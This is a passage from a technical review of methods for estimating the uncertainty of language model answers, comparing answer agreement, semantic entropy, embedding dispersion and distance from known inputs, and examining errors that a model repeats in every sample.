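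Whether repeated predictions are worthwhile depends on how much compute or time a real trial takes. In the prompt search of Schneider and colleagues, the whole budget of 25 evaluations took 32,975 model calls. Ten predictions for each of the 250 prompts in their pool would add 2,500 calls, slightly fewer than two evaluations take. With 5,000 candidates, ten predictions each would take 50,000 calls, more than the entire budget, and fifty each would take 250,000. It might be better to use those calls to score prompts directly. When a trial is a week-long laboratory experiment, even 250,000 calls may be reasonable.

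Grouping answers by meaning takes little computation compared with generating them. Ten answers form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, but the procedure compares each answer with only one member of each group. Kuhn and colleagues' classifier is also small enough to judge a pair faster than a large model generates one token.

### The consistency hypothesis

Researchers used agreement for several years before anyone tested its main assumption in a general form. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned it into three statements about the similarity between sampled answers. Each says that right answers have a higher average similarity than wrong ones, but the comparison group changes:

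| Statement | Right answers compared with | Wrong answers compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | other right answers | right answers |
| Sim-Separate | other right answers | other wrong answers |
| Sim-Any | all other answers | all other answers |

Only Sim-Any is directly useful to a searcher, who doesn't know which answers are right. If it holds, an answer's average similarity to the other samples can serve as a confidence score.

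Xiao and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Their main similarity measure was the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They divided each dataset at random into groups of questions and ran a one-sided t-test in each group to see whether average similarity was higher for right answers. They calculated the share of groups that passed at the 5 percent level for different group sizes.

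All three statements held on average in all eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarization and the translation of questions into SQL, a database language. Sim-Correct showed the largest difference. The results were weakest for summaries, probably because good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. The pattern was also much clearer for groups of questions than for single ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, groups had to contain about five questions before 60 percent of the groups fit the pattern. This is partly because right and wrong answers can't be compared on a question whose answers are all right or all wrong.

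The tests probably make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Thirty answers form 435 pairs, and a t-test treats these as independent even though each answer appears in 29 of them. In question answering and summarization, Xiao and colleagues also judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer. A right answer in unusual words would therefore count as both dissimilar and wrong, which favours the hypothesis. The SQL results don't have this second problem, because a query counted as right if it returned the right data.

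The average similarity also did well as a confidence score. The table compares its AUROC with those of two measures that require token probabilities. The models were IBM's Granite 13B for CoQA (questions about a passage) and TriviaQA, and Code Llama 34B for Spider (SQL).

| Confidence score | CoQA | TriviaQA | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of similarities | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Harmonic mean of similarities | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
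| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

An AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85 is useful for ranking, and the score needed no labels. The lead on Spider is the most convincing because correctness there did not depend on wording.

### Learning to combine similarities

A plain average treats all similarities alike. Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBA UQ*, tested whether a small set of labelled questions could teach a better rule. One method starts from the prior odds that an answer is right and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each of its similarities s_k to the other samples:

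odds(right) = prior odds × Π P(s_k | right) / P(s_k | wrong)

The formula assumes that the similarities are independent evidence. Suppose the prior odds are even and an answer has nine similarities, each twice as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. The formula then gives odds of 512 to 1, a probability of 0.998. But if the nine overlap so much that they carry only as much information as two independent ones, the odds should be 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Bhattacharjya and colleagues suspect that this assumption explains why the method ranked answers well but was often badly calibrated.

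Their other method trains a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on the similarities. Compared with the plain average, it raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 and cut the calibration error from 0.272 to 0.041 on CoQA with Llama 3.3 70B. On Spider with Code Llama, the calibration error fell from 0.238 to 0.036, but the AUROC rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. On dialogue summaries with Llama, neither measure changed much.

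These gains are mostly in calibration, the less important quality for a search. The random forest, like a probe, also needs more labels than a searcher can usually provide. Bhattacharjya and colleagues trained it on half of each dataset.

### Many samples against one

Repeated sampling is worth the extra compute only if a searcher can learn more from it than from one answer. Thoria and colleagues compared the two on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using three open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They measured agreement among 15 solutions per question. For the single-answer method, they computed ten statistics from one solution's token probabilities, such as average entropy, and trained a classifier to predict failure from them.

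Agreement scored about 0.78 and the single-solution classifier about 0.42 on the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, one flags questions from most to least suspicious. Precision is the share of flagged questions that the model got wrong, and recall is the share of all its errors flagged so far. The area averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the error rate.

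The difference is large, but agreement used 15 times as many solutions. Adding the token statistics to agreement improved the area by another 0.026 to 0.045, though this gain could be due to chance because there were so few questions.

A single solution may still help decide which questions are worth sampling more. For Gemma4-31B, Thoria and colleagues could skip repeated sampling on the 30 percent of questions where the single-solution classifier was most confident, without missing any question on which the majority answer was wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, they could skip 20 percent. With 5,000 candidates and ten samples each, skipping repeated sampling on 30 percent would save nine calls per skipped candidate, or about 13,500 in total. However, the classifier needs labelled failures and access to token probabilities.

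### Beam search

Random sampling often returns the same short answer again and again. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and found that 30 to 50 percent of the short ones were duplicates. They propose beam search, which builds several answers in parallel. At each step it extends every partial answer with possible next tokens and keeps only the M most probable results. It ends with M different strings b₁ to b_M and their probabilities p(b_i). The uncertainty of a chosen answer y is then its average dissimilarity to these strings, weighted by probability:

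U(y) = Σ w_i · (1 − s(b_i, y)), with w_i = p(b_i) / Σ p(b_j)

Here s is a similarity between 0 and 1. Duplicates have some use when a searcher counts answers, because agreement measures how often an answer recurs. Beam search gets the same information from the model's probabilities and fills the places duplicates would have taken with rarer answers. It also returns the same strings every time, which removes the noise between runs.

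In exchange, it ignores every answer outside the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues prove when the exchange pays. The dissimilarity lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of its average over M random samples is at most 1/(2√M). The error from beam search is at most 1 − m, where m is the total probability of the answers in the beam. Beam search is therefore guaranteed to have the smaller expected squared error when

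m > 1 − 1/(2√M)

as long as the sampling error is at its maximum. For ten answers the threshold is 0.842, which 22.7 percent of the trivia questions reached. When the spread of dissimilarities is smaller, the sampling error shrinks too, and the exact condition depends on how far the ignored answers differ from those in the beam.

In practice, beam search helped more widely than that, improving this dissimilarity score for all six models tested when results were averaged over six question-answering datasets. The measure was the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 when answers are discarded at random and 1 when they are discarded in the best possible order. The ratio rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.379 to 0.417 for the post-trained version, but by only 0.001 for the pre-trained Qwen 3 8B. Beam search also raised the ratio for semantic entropy from 0.401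 to 0.472 on the pre-trained Gemma 3 4B. Part of that gain may come from a difference in the formula, since Fadeeva and colleagues weight the groups of answers equally in the sampled version and by probability in the beam version.

The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more. Wang and colleagues had already found that voting works less well with beam search than with random sampling when models reason before they answer. On a set of algebra questions, with ten solutions per problem, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 21.2 percent with beam search and 25.3 percent with random sampling, because the beams contained less varied reasoning. Beam search could therefore suit a searcher who asks an open-weight model for only a predicted score, but probably not one who wants the model to reason first.

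### Errors have to vary

All of these methods assume that a model's wrong answers vary more from sample to sample than its right ones, since otherwise the spread of its answers would not indicate correctness. Suppose a model answers 75 out of 100 questions the same way every time. If its errors always scatter, all 75 answers are right. If 15 of the 75 are wrong answers that recur in every sample (self-consistent errors), an agreement of 1.0 means only an 80 percent chance of being right. Taking 50 samples instead of ten would not separate the 15 from the other 60, because the model repeats its answer every time on all 75 questions.

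Bhattacharjya and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption has empirical support but still needs theoretical justification, and that it is unclear when it fails. The consistency hypothesis doesn't settle this, because right and wrong answers can differ on average even if many errors repeat. Xiao and colleagues found that, on two of the SQL datasets, all three statements of the hypothesis held less strongly for a model fine-tuned on such queries than for one that had only seen examples in its prompt. They suggest that fine-tuning may have made the wrong answers less varied. If so, training a model to predict scores for a particular search could improve its predictions but make agreement a worse guide to the remaining errors.

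## The case for distance between embeddings

Agreement treats any two answers as either the same or different. Embeddings allow a finer comparison because encoders (the models that produce them) tend to place texts with similar meanings close together. A searcher can embed a model's repeated answers to a question and measure how widely they are spread (their embedding dispersion). A searcher can also embed a new input and measure how far it lies from known inputs, such as prompts with measured scores.

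Answer agreement and embedding distance can give opposite estimates of uncertainty. Suppose a chemist asks a model for the likely yield of a procedure unlike anything tested so far, and the model answers 0.62 five times. The agreement suggests low uncertainty, but the procedure's embedding is far from that of any known procedure, which suggests high uncertainty. If the chemist then asks why a well-tested procedure sometimes fails, the model may give five different explanations even though the procedure is familiar.

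### Measuring the spread of answers

Agreement and embedding distance both rely on the premise that a model should give much the same answer every time if it has learned the answer to a question. The case for embedding distance is that when the model is guessing, the distance between its guesses is informative too. Answers split between Lyon and Marseille probably reflect more information about an event's location than answers split between Lyon and Osaka, though agreement is the same in both cases. Measuring the distance takes one encoder pass per answer and needs no labels, token probabilities or entailment classifier.

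Let u₁ to u_N be the embeddings of N answers, each scaled to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest measure is the average similarity over all pairs, where a low value indicates uncertainty:

S = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ uᵢ·uⱼ, summed over pairs with i < j

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, propose radial dispersion, the total distance of the answers from their centroid ū, which is the average of the embeddings:

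R = Σ |uᵢ − ū|₁

The subscript 1 marks the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences coordinate by coordinate.

Semantic volume measures how much space the answers take up. As Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe it, the determinant of the table of dot products reflects the volume of the slanted box that the embeddings span. A version used by Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, subtracts the centroid from every embedding before computing the table G:

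V = ln det(G + εI), with ε = 0.000001

The small constant is needed because embeddings always add up to zero after their centroid is subtracted. The box they span is therefore flat, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm would be minus infinity without the constant.

The table below shows the three measures for two sets of three answers with two-dimensional embeddings. The embeddings in the close set are (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6), and those in the wide set are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1).

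| Measure | Close set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise similarity, S | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Radial dispersion, R | 0.85 | 2.27 |
| Semantic volume, V | −21.8 | −16.7 |

In the wide set, the pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and their average is 0.47. The centroid is (0.60, 0.53), and the three L1 distances from it are 0.93, 0.27 and 1.07, for a total of 2.27. The values of V mean little by themselves because they depend on ε, but the difference of 5.1 corresponds to a triangle with 12.5 times the area.

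These measures are more closely related than they look from their formulas. For embeddings of length 1, the average squared Euclidean distance from the centroid equals (1 − S)(N − 1)/N, so with a fixed number of answers it ranks questions exactly as average similarity does. The L1 norm breaks this equivalence, but not for a very good reason, since it depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. In a plane, a gap of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 along an axis and 1.41 along a diagonal. Rotating all the embeddings together would therefore change R but none of the similarities. The choice of norm made little difference in the tests of *Distance Is All You Need*, with an average AUROC of 0.789 for L1 and 0.782 for Euclidean distance.

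### What counting groups leaves out

If an entailment classifier judged that the three answers in each set all had different meanings, semantic entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10, for both sets. The measures in the table all differ between the two sets.

Long answers make this problem common, because each is likely to contain some detail the others lack. When ten answers form ten groups, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 whatever their content. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of groups they formed on a set of reading questions. Newer models also wrote longer answers. Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 4.1 words across five question sets, compared with 2.3 for Llama2-7B's.

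Their alternative skips the grouping and works directly with the similarity sᵢⱼ of each pair of answers:

E = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

The inner sum is large when answer i has close neighbours, so E is high when most answers are isolated. A small τ gives the nearest neighbours more weight. Discrete semantic entropy is the special case in which all pairs within a group have the same fixed similarity and all other pairs have a similarity of minus infinity, so it ignores the distances between answers.

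With ten answers per question, the new measure raised the average AUROC on question answering from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain was much larger for summaries written by Phi-3-mini, for which the prediction–rejection ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.64. For translations, the ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.75.

However, these experiments used word overlap to measure similarity. With embeddings, the ratio was 0.56 for summaries and still 0.75 for translations. The results are good evidence for measuring similarity by degrees, but weaker evidence for doing so with embeddings. Embeddings did clearly beat semantic entropy on summaries, though.

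### Does spread predict errors?

*Distance Is All You Need* tested radial dispersion on four open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using ten answers per question. These are the AUROCs for each set of questions, averaged over the four models:

| Questions | Agreement | Semantic entropy | Radial dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
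| SciQ (science) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| SVAMP (mathematical word problems) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Radial dispersion beat answer agreement by 3.3 points on average, but more than four fifths of that lead came from GPQA. Models answered the GPQA questions in free text, where counting matching answers hardly works. When answers were numbers, distance improved on agreement very little. The GPQA results also depend on a lenient test of correctness, which accepts any answer whose word-overlap score with a reference answer is above 0.3.

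Phillips and colleagues instead reduce the number of dimensions, find a few extreme points whose mixtures approximately reproduce all the answers, and compute the volume of the shape these points enclose. They prove that the logarithm of this volume is an upper bound on the entropy of any distribution inside the shape. The entropy reaches this bound only if the answers fill the shape evenly, which sampled answers rarely do. Nineteen identical answers and one outlier can enclose about as much space as an even split between the same two answers, though the first case suggests far more certainty.

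This volume had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 13 of 20 comparisons, across four models and five benchmarks. One of the benchmarks tested for ambiguous questions rather than wrong answers. The original semantic volume beat semantic entropy in only five comparisons. The results varied a lot by task. With Llama3.1-8b, the new volume scored 0.816 on science questions and semantic entropy scored 0.770, but on medical questions the new volume scored 0.672 and semantic entropy scored 0.720.

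The evidence is better for long answers. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, had language models write 10 to 20 texts of about 500 words on each of many people, trivia subjects and books. Another model checked the claims against reference documents from Wikipedia. The researchers then tested how well the spread of the texts on a topic predicted the average share of claims that were true. Their measure, semantic isotropy, is

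I = −Σ λₖ ln λₖ / ln N

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by N. It is 0 when all the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are all at right angles. The close and wide sets above score 0.22 and 0.58. The table gives R², the share of the variation in factual accuracy that each measure explains, for five of the eight combinations of topic and model. The last column shows the range over 13 encoders.

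| Topics and model | Semantic entropy | Best rival measure | Semantic isotropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Biographies, GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.31 to 0.47 |
| Books, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Trivia subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.27 |
| Trivia subjects, GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.14 |

Semantic entropy explained almost nothing in most of these tests, which is expected if nearly every long text forms its own group. The best competing method on biographies checks the statements in each text against the other texts. It took about 300 seconds for a batch of 20, while isotropy took 1.8 seconds. A searcher who asks a model for hypotheses or written procedures would get similar long texts, but a factually accurate text does not necessarily score high on the objective.

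Ghinassi and colleagues had reason to be sceptical of spread, since they were proposing a rival method based on the steps of a model's reasoning. They collected six answers to each of 3,730 questions about sound, images and video, and used radial dispersion (as an average Euclidean distance) and semantic volume as baselines. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, they found these baselines "considerably stronger than we anticipated". On audio questions, both had AUROCs of about 0.67, while agreement scored 0.45, worse than chance. On visual questions, agreement did better than both, at 0.72 against about 0.61.

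Agreement can't rank questions that all have the same level of agreement. Among such questions, spread still had an AUROC of 0.75 on Gemini's audio questions, so it clearly added information there. This did not hold for the other model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, where agreement averaged 0.66 across the four types of question, compared with 0.58 for radial dispersion and 0.59 for semantic volume. On questions that combined sound and images, both measures of spread were near chance. A searcher would therefore need some labelled answers to know whether spread is worth using with a given model and task.

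### Distance from known inputs

When a model repeats the same error every time, its answers agree perfectly and have no spread, so neither agreement nor spread reveals the error. Distance from known inputs doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use the model's answers.

The reason to expect larger errors far from known inputs is simple. Let d be the distance between an untested prompt x and the nearest prompt with a measured score, x′. If scores change by at most L per unit of distance, then

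|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d

where f is the objective. With L = 0.5, a searcher who predicts that x will score the same as x′ is off by at most 0.05 at a distance of 0.1, but could be off by 0.30 at a distance of 0.6. The prediction may still be accurate at the larger distance, but the evidence no longer guarantees it. The whole argument depends on nearby texts having similar scores.

Having several known inputs nearby also helps, because their measurement errors partly cancel out. If single scores have a standard error of 0.10, the average of four has a standard error of 0.05. This is a reason to use the density of known inputs around x instead of only the distance to the nearest one. One such measure is

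D(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2h²)

where dᵢ is the distance from x to the i-th of n known inputs, and h sets how quickly an input's contribution fades with distance.

For a language model, the known inputs are its training data. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues tested this idea in *LMD3* (2024) by adding paraphrases of test questions to the fine-tuning data, which raised the measured density around those questions. The increase in density predicted how much the model's performance improved. This is better evidence than a correlation between familiar questions and right answers, because the researchers changed the data themselves. They also found that density in the pre-training data explained a significant part of the variation in how well a model predicted text, but predicting text well is different from answering correctly.

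A searcher can rarely repeat this measurement for a commercial model, since developers seldom publish their training data. Familiarity with a topic also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because training data can contain the same misconception thousands of times. Both problems are smaller when the known inputs are the texts the search has already evaluated, because the searcher has the full list and a measured score for each text.

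Distance from known inputs is a more natural guide to exploration than the spread of answers. Testing one candidate immediately reduces the distance for all its neighbours, so the uncertainty estimate falls where the search has gained evidence. A Gaussian process uses the same distances in its kernel.

### Where the distances mislead

Encoders respond to topic and wording as well as to what a text claims. Two sentences that differ only by the word "not" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an encoder may place them close together despite the contradiction. Suppose five answers state that a catalyst raises the yield and five state that it does not, with a similarity of 0.95 between the two sides and 1 within each. The average similarity is 0.97, which looks like near-perfect consensus. Ten paraphrases of a single answer, with similarities of 0.85, would appear more than five times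 as dispersed. With a good classifier, agreement would be 0.5 for the contradictory answers and 1 for the paraphrases.

Phillips and colleagues show a milder version of this with a trivia question whose answer was Indonesia. The wrong answers "Brazil" and "Pakistan" are also countries, so they were closer to the right one than answers such as "not specified". A model that names a different country each time could therefore seem more certain than one that alternates between the right answer and "not specified".

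A uniform style can also hide disagreement. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the poor results for GPT-4.1 Mini on trivia subjects to texts that stayed uniform in style even when their content was false.

Defenders can reply that answers to the same question share a topic, so topic should matter less for the differences between them, and that spread often predicts errors despite these flaws. This is a reasonable defence of spread, but it helps less with distance from known inputs, because a new prompt may differ from the tested ones in topic, wording and quality at once, and the encoder combines these differences into a single number. Defenders could also replace embeddings with an entailment classifier's score, which should detect contradictions. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* tried this and got 0.57 on summaries and 0.73 on translations, practically the same as with embeddings.

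Embedding distance has particular difficulty with numbers. *Distance Is All You Need* describes "1" and "10" as semantically distant, but it doesn't measure how far apart its encoder places them. On SVAMP, where the answers are numbers, counting matching answers beat radial dispersion for three of the four models. A searcher who asks for predicted scores can avoid the problem by using the variance of the sampled scores.

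The choice of encoder matters a lot and is hard to make in advance. On texts by Llama 3.1 8B, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 encoder was the best of the 13 on books (R² of 0.33) but the worst on trivia subjects (0.00). On those trivia subjects, isotropy computed with five of the encoders did worse than perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities (R² of 0.09), although Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that isotropy beats all the existing measures with every encoder. Larger encoders were not reliably better. Nomic v1 did fairly well throughout, so it might be a sensible default for a searcher with no labels.

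Answer length affects both the embeddings and the tests of them. A single vector may not capture everything in a long text, though Bhardwaj and colleagues found fairly steady results for most encoders between about 125 and 1,000 words. Phillips and colleagues point out that if longer answers both spread more and score lower on word overlap with a short reference, spread will seem to predict errors even when it only reflects length. A searcher can reduce this effect by asking for answers of a fixed length. The sampling temperature should also stay fixed, since a higher temperature would probably spread the answers out whether or not the model can answer the question correctly.

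Some methods also need thresholds. Phillips and colleagues used a labelled tenth of their data to choose the volume above which they flagged an answer as wrong. Methods that use distance to group answers need a cutoff too, although a search that only ranks candidates does not. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) merges groups of answers until the average cosine distance between them exceeds 0.35. It then raises the entropy of the groups when, for example, the answers in the largest one are spread out. This adjustment increased the AUROC on trivia questions from 0.77 to 0.88.

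That gain is hard to interpret, because Karimi and colleagues also used embeddings to grade the answers, counting an answer as correct if it was close enough to a reference answer. If the encoder placed "Sydney" very near "Canberra", the method would miss the disagreement between them, and the test would count "Sydney" as a correct answer when asked for the capital of Australia.

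## Errors that repeat in every sample

Neither agreement nor embedding dispersion can reveal a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. How much this matters depends on how common such errors are and whether a searcher can find them another way.

### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, have a model answer a question by taking the most probable token at each step, then answer it 15 more times with random sampling. They call a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples match its meaning, and an inconsistent error if any does not.

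They then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the SciQ science questions:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance on self-consistent errors, but this follows largely from the definition. If one computes entropy by counting groups of answers, every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. No right answer can then rank as more certain, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5, and it falls below 0.5 when the samples for some right answers vary. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't use repeated samples. Self-consistent errors also look more like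 right answers than other errors do in the model's probabilities and hidden states, although the probe still separated them from right answers fairly well.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions with 20 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, and a large model answers them with 5 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors. If all their right answers are unanimous, a searcher who trusts only unanimous answers accepts 80 from the small model and 95 from the large one, and 10 are wrong in each case. The error rate among accepted answers is only slightly lower for the large model (10.5 percent, against 12.5 percent), even though it makes half as many errors overall.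 Agreement also flags only a third of the large model's errors, compared with two thirds of the small model's.

### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026) measured how often high agreement goes with a wrong answer in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each run, from three sizes of OpenAI's gpt-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, whose questions have four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was lowest on both benchmarks for the full-size gpt-4.1, which also had the highest average agreement on GPQA.

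The table gives error rates on GPQA. The last column follows from Ding's other figures.

| Model | Questions with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, asked to reason first | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

If gpt-4.1's answers are accepted only when agreement is at least 0.8, 48 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, hardly better than the 52 percent error rate on all questions. The same rule is much more useful for gpt-4.1-mini with reasoning, reducing the error rate from 42 to 28 percent.

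Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. Ding put 48 of the questions to two of the models again, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The most common answer kept the same content across orders on only 35 percent of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56 percent for gpt-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15 percent of the time, regardless of its content. Accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46 to 39 percent for gpt-4.1, though 48 questions are too few to measure these drops precisely. Repeated sampling with a fixed order cannot reveal a preference for a position, because each option has the same position in every sample.

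The main dataset lacks exact model versions and run dates, and participants wrote their own prompts, so Ding repeated the comparison of gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini with recorded versions, a single prompt and 20 samples on each of 48 questions. Both models got 48 percent right, but average agreement was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.35 for gpt-4.1 and 0.41 for gpt-4.1-mini, a difference that could easily be chance. The rerun supports the finding that the larger model gave more consistent answers without being more accurate, but it can't confirm that its agreement was a worse guide to correctness.

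Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any confidence measure can do, because guesses are sometimes right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates this limit for Gemma-3-12B, which got 38.6 percent of GPQA questions right. If the model knew some answers and guessed uniformly at random on the rest, it knew only 18 percent, and more than half of its right answers were lucky. Since no measure based on the model's outputs can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, the highest possible AUROC is 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605, which is poor, but less so against a limit of 0.735 than against a perfect score of 1. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for a searcher who asks for a predicted score or a free-text answer.

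### Why more samples do not help

Taking more samples makes a vote more reliable only if the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30 percent of samples and one particular wrong answer in 50 percent. A vote over 64 samples is then right only about 3 percent of the time.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested majority voting with two small models on GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 answers gave lower expected accuracy than a single answer on 56.6 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the majority was right 52.5 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent at lower agreement.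 Llama's majority was right only 28.6 percent of the time even at high agreement. But Llama was barely better than random guessing on these questions, so its results are weak evidence about more capable models.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined where agreement on wrong answers comes from. In their data, a run is one batch of samples for a question. They set one run aside and used the others to estimate how often the model gives each answer to that question. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared the agreement in simulated and real runs whose most common answer was wrong:

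φ = average agreement in simulated wrong runs / average agreement in real wrong runs

A φ of 1 means that a fixed preference for certain answers fully accounts for the agreement. For five open-weight models on GPQA and AIME, φ was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten cases, with the small excess due to estimation error. This is expected, since samples from one model with one prompt should be independent draws from the same distribution. Extra samples therefore give a more precise estimate of the model's preference but no new evidence about whether the preferred answer is right.

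When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Ding's gpt-4.1 data, φ was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. The shortfall could reflect something about these models, or it could come from the data collection, since different runs used different participants' prompts. A simulation that let the model's preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the shortfall on AIME. The model may have consistently given one wrong answer to one participant's prompt and a different wrong answer to another's.

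### Reasoning on and off

Comparisons between models can't isolate what makes errors repeat, because models differ in size, data and training all at once. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each of which can use the same weights to answer with or without a chain of reasoning. Each model answered every question in five mathematics and multiple-choice question sets eight times in each mode.

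The main measure was the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is the number of those that give answer a. If a model gives four wrong answers and three are identical, the index is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3), or 0.5. The index ranges from 0, when all the wrong answers are different, to 1, when all are identical.

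Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of questions). With the 8-billion-parameter model it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA, and with the larger model it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The ten results are not fully independent because they come from only two models. Althoubi also repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that remained, so the increase isn't simply due to reasoning leaving a harder set of unsolved problems.

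More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but the spread of wrong answers can decide a vote only when fewer than half the samples are right. Reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9 to 13.6 percent, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting gained about a quarter of the accuracy still available, with or without reasoning. Agreement also remained a good guide to correctness there, with an AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter model of 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other four sets, the figures were 0.81 and 0.87. These results are much better than those for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, so the usefulness of agreement depends heavily on the questions.

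Althoubi tested seven ways to give more weight in a vote to answers the model is more confident in. The tests covered eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5 percent of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 percent of cases.

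The sign of such weights can change, which is one reason to distrust them. In a rule fitted to six confidence signals, the log-probability of the answer had a weight of +0.13 for the 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning and −0.18 with it. With reasoning, the rule therefore treated a more probable answer as less likely to be right. Althoubi suggests that, by then, the probability mostly reflects how firmly the reasoning has committed to an answer. The larger model had a negative weight in both modes, so the evidence for a reversal comes from only one model. A weight in a combined rule can also turn negative because the signals overlap, even if the signal on its own predicts correctness. Still, a searcher without labelled answers could not check the sign.

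### Newer models and agents

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. Tan and colleagues used models of up to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 generations, Bahuguna used one model with 7 billion and one with 8 billion, and Althoubi's largest model had 32 billion. Ding's rerun used the April 2025 version of gpt-4.1.

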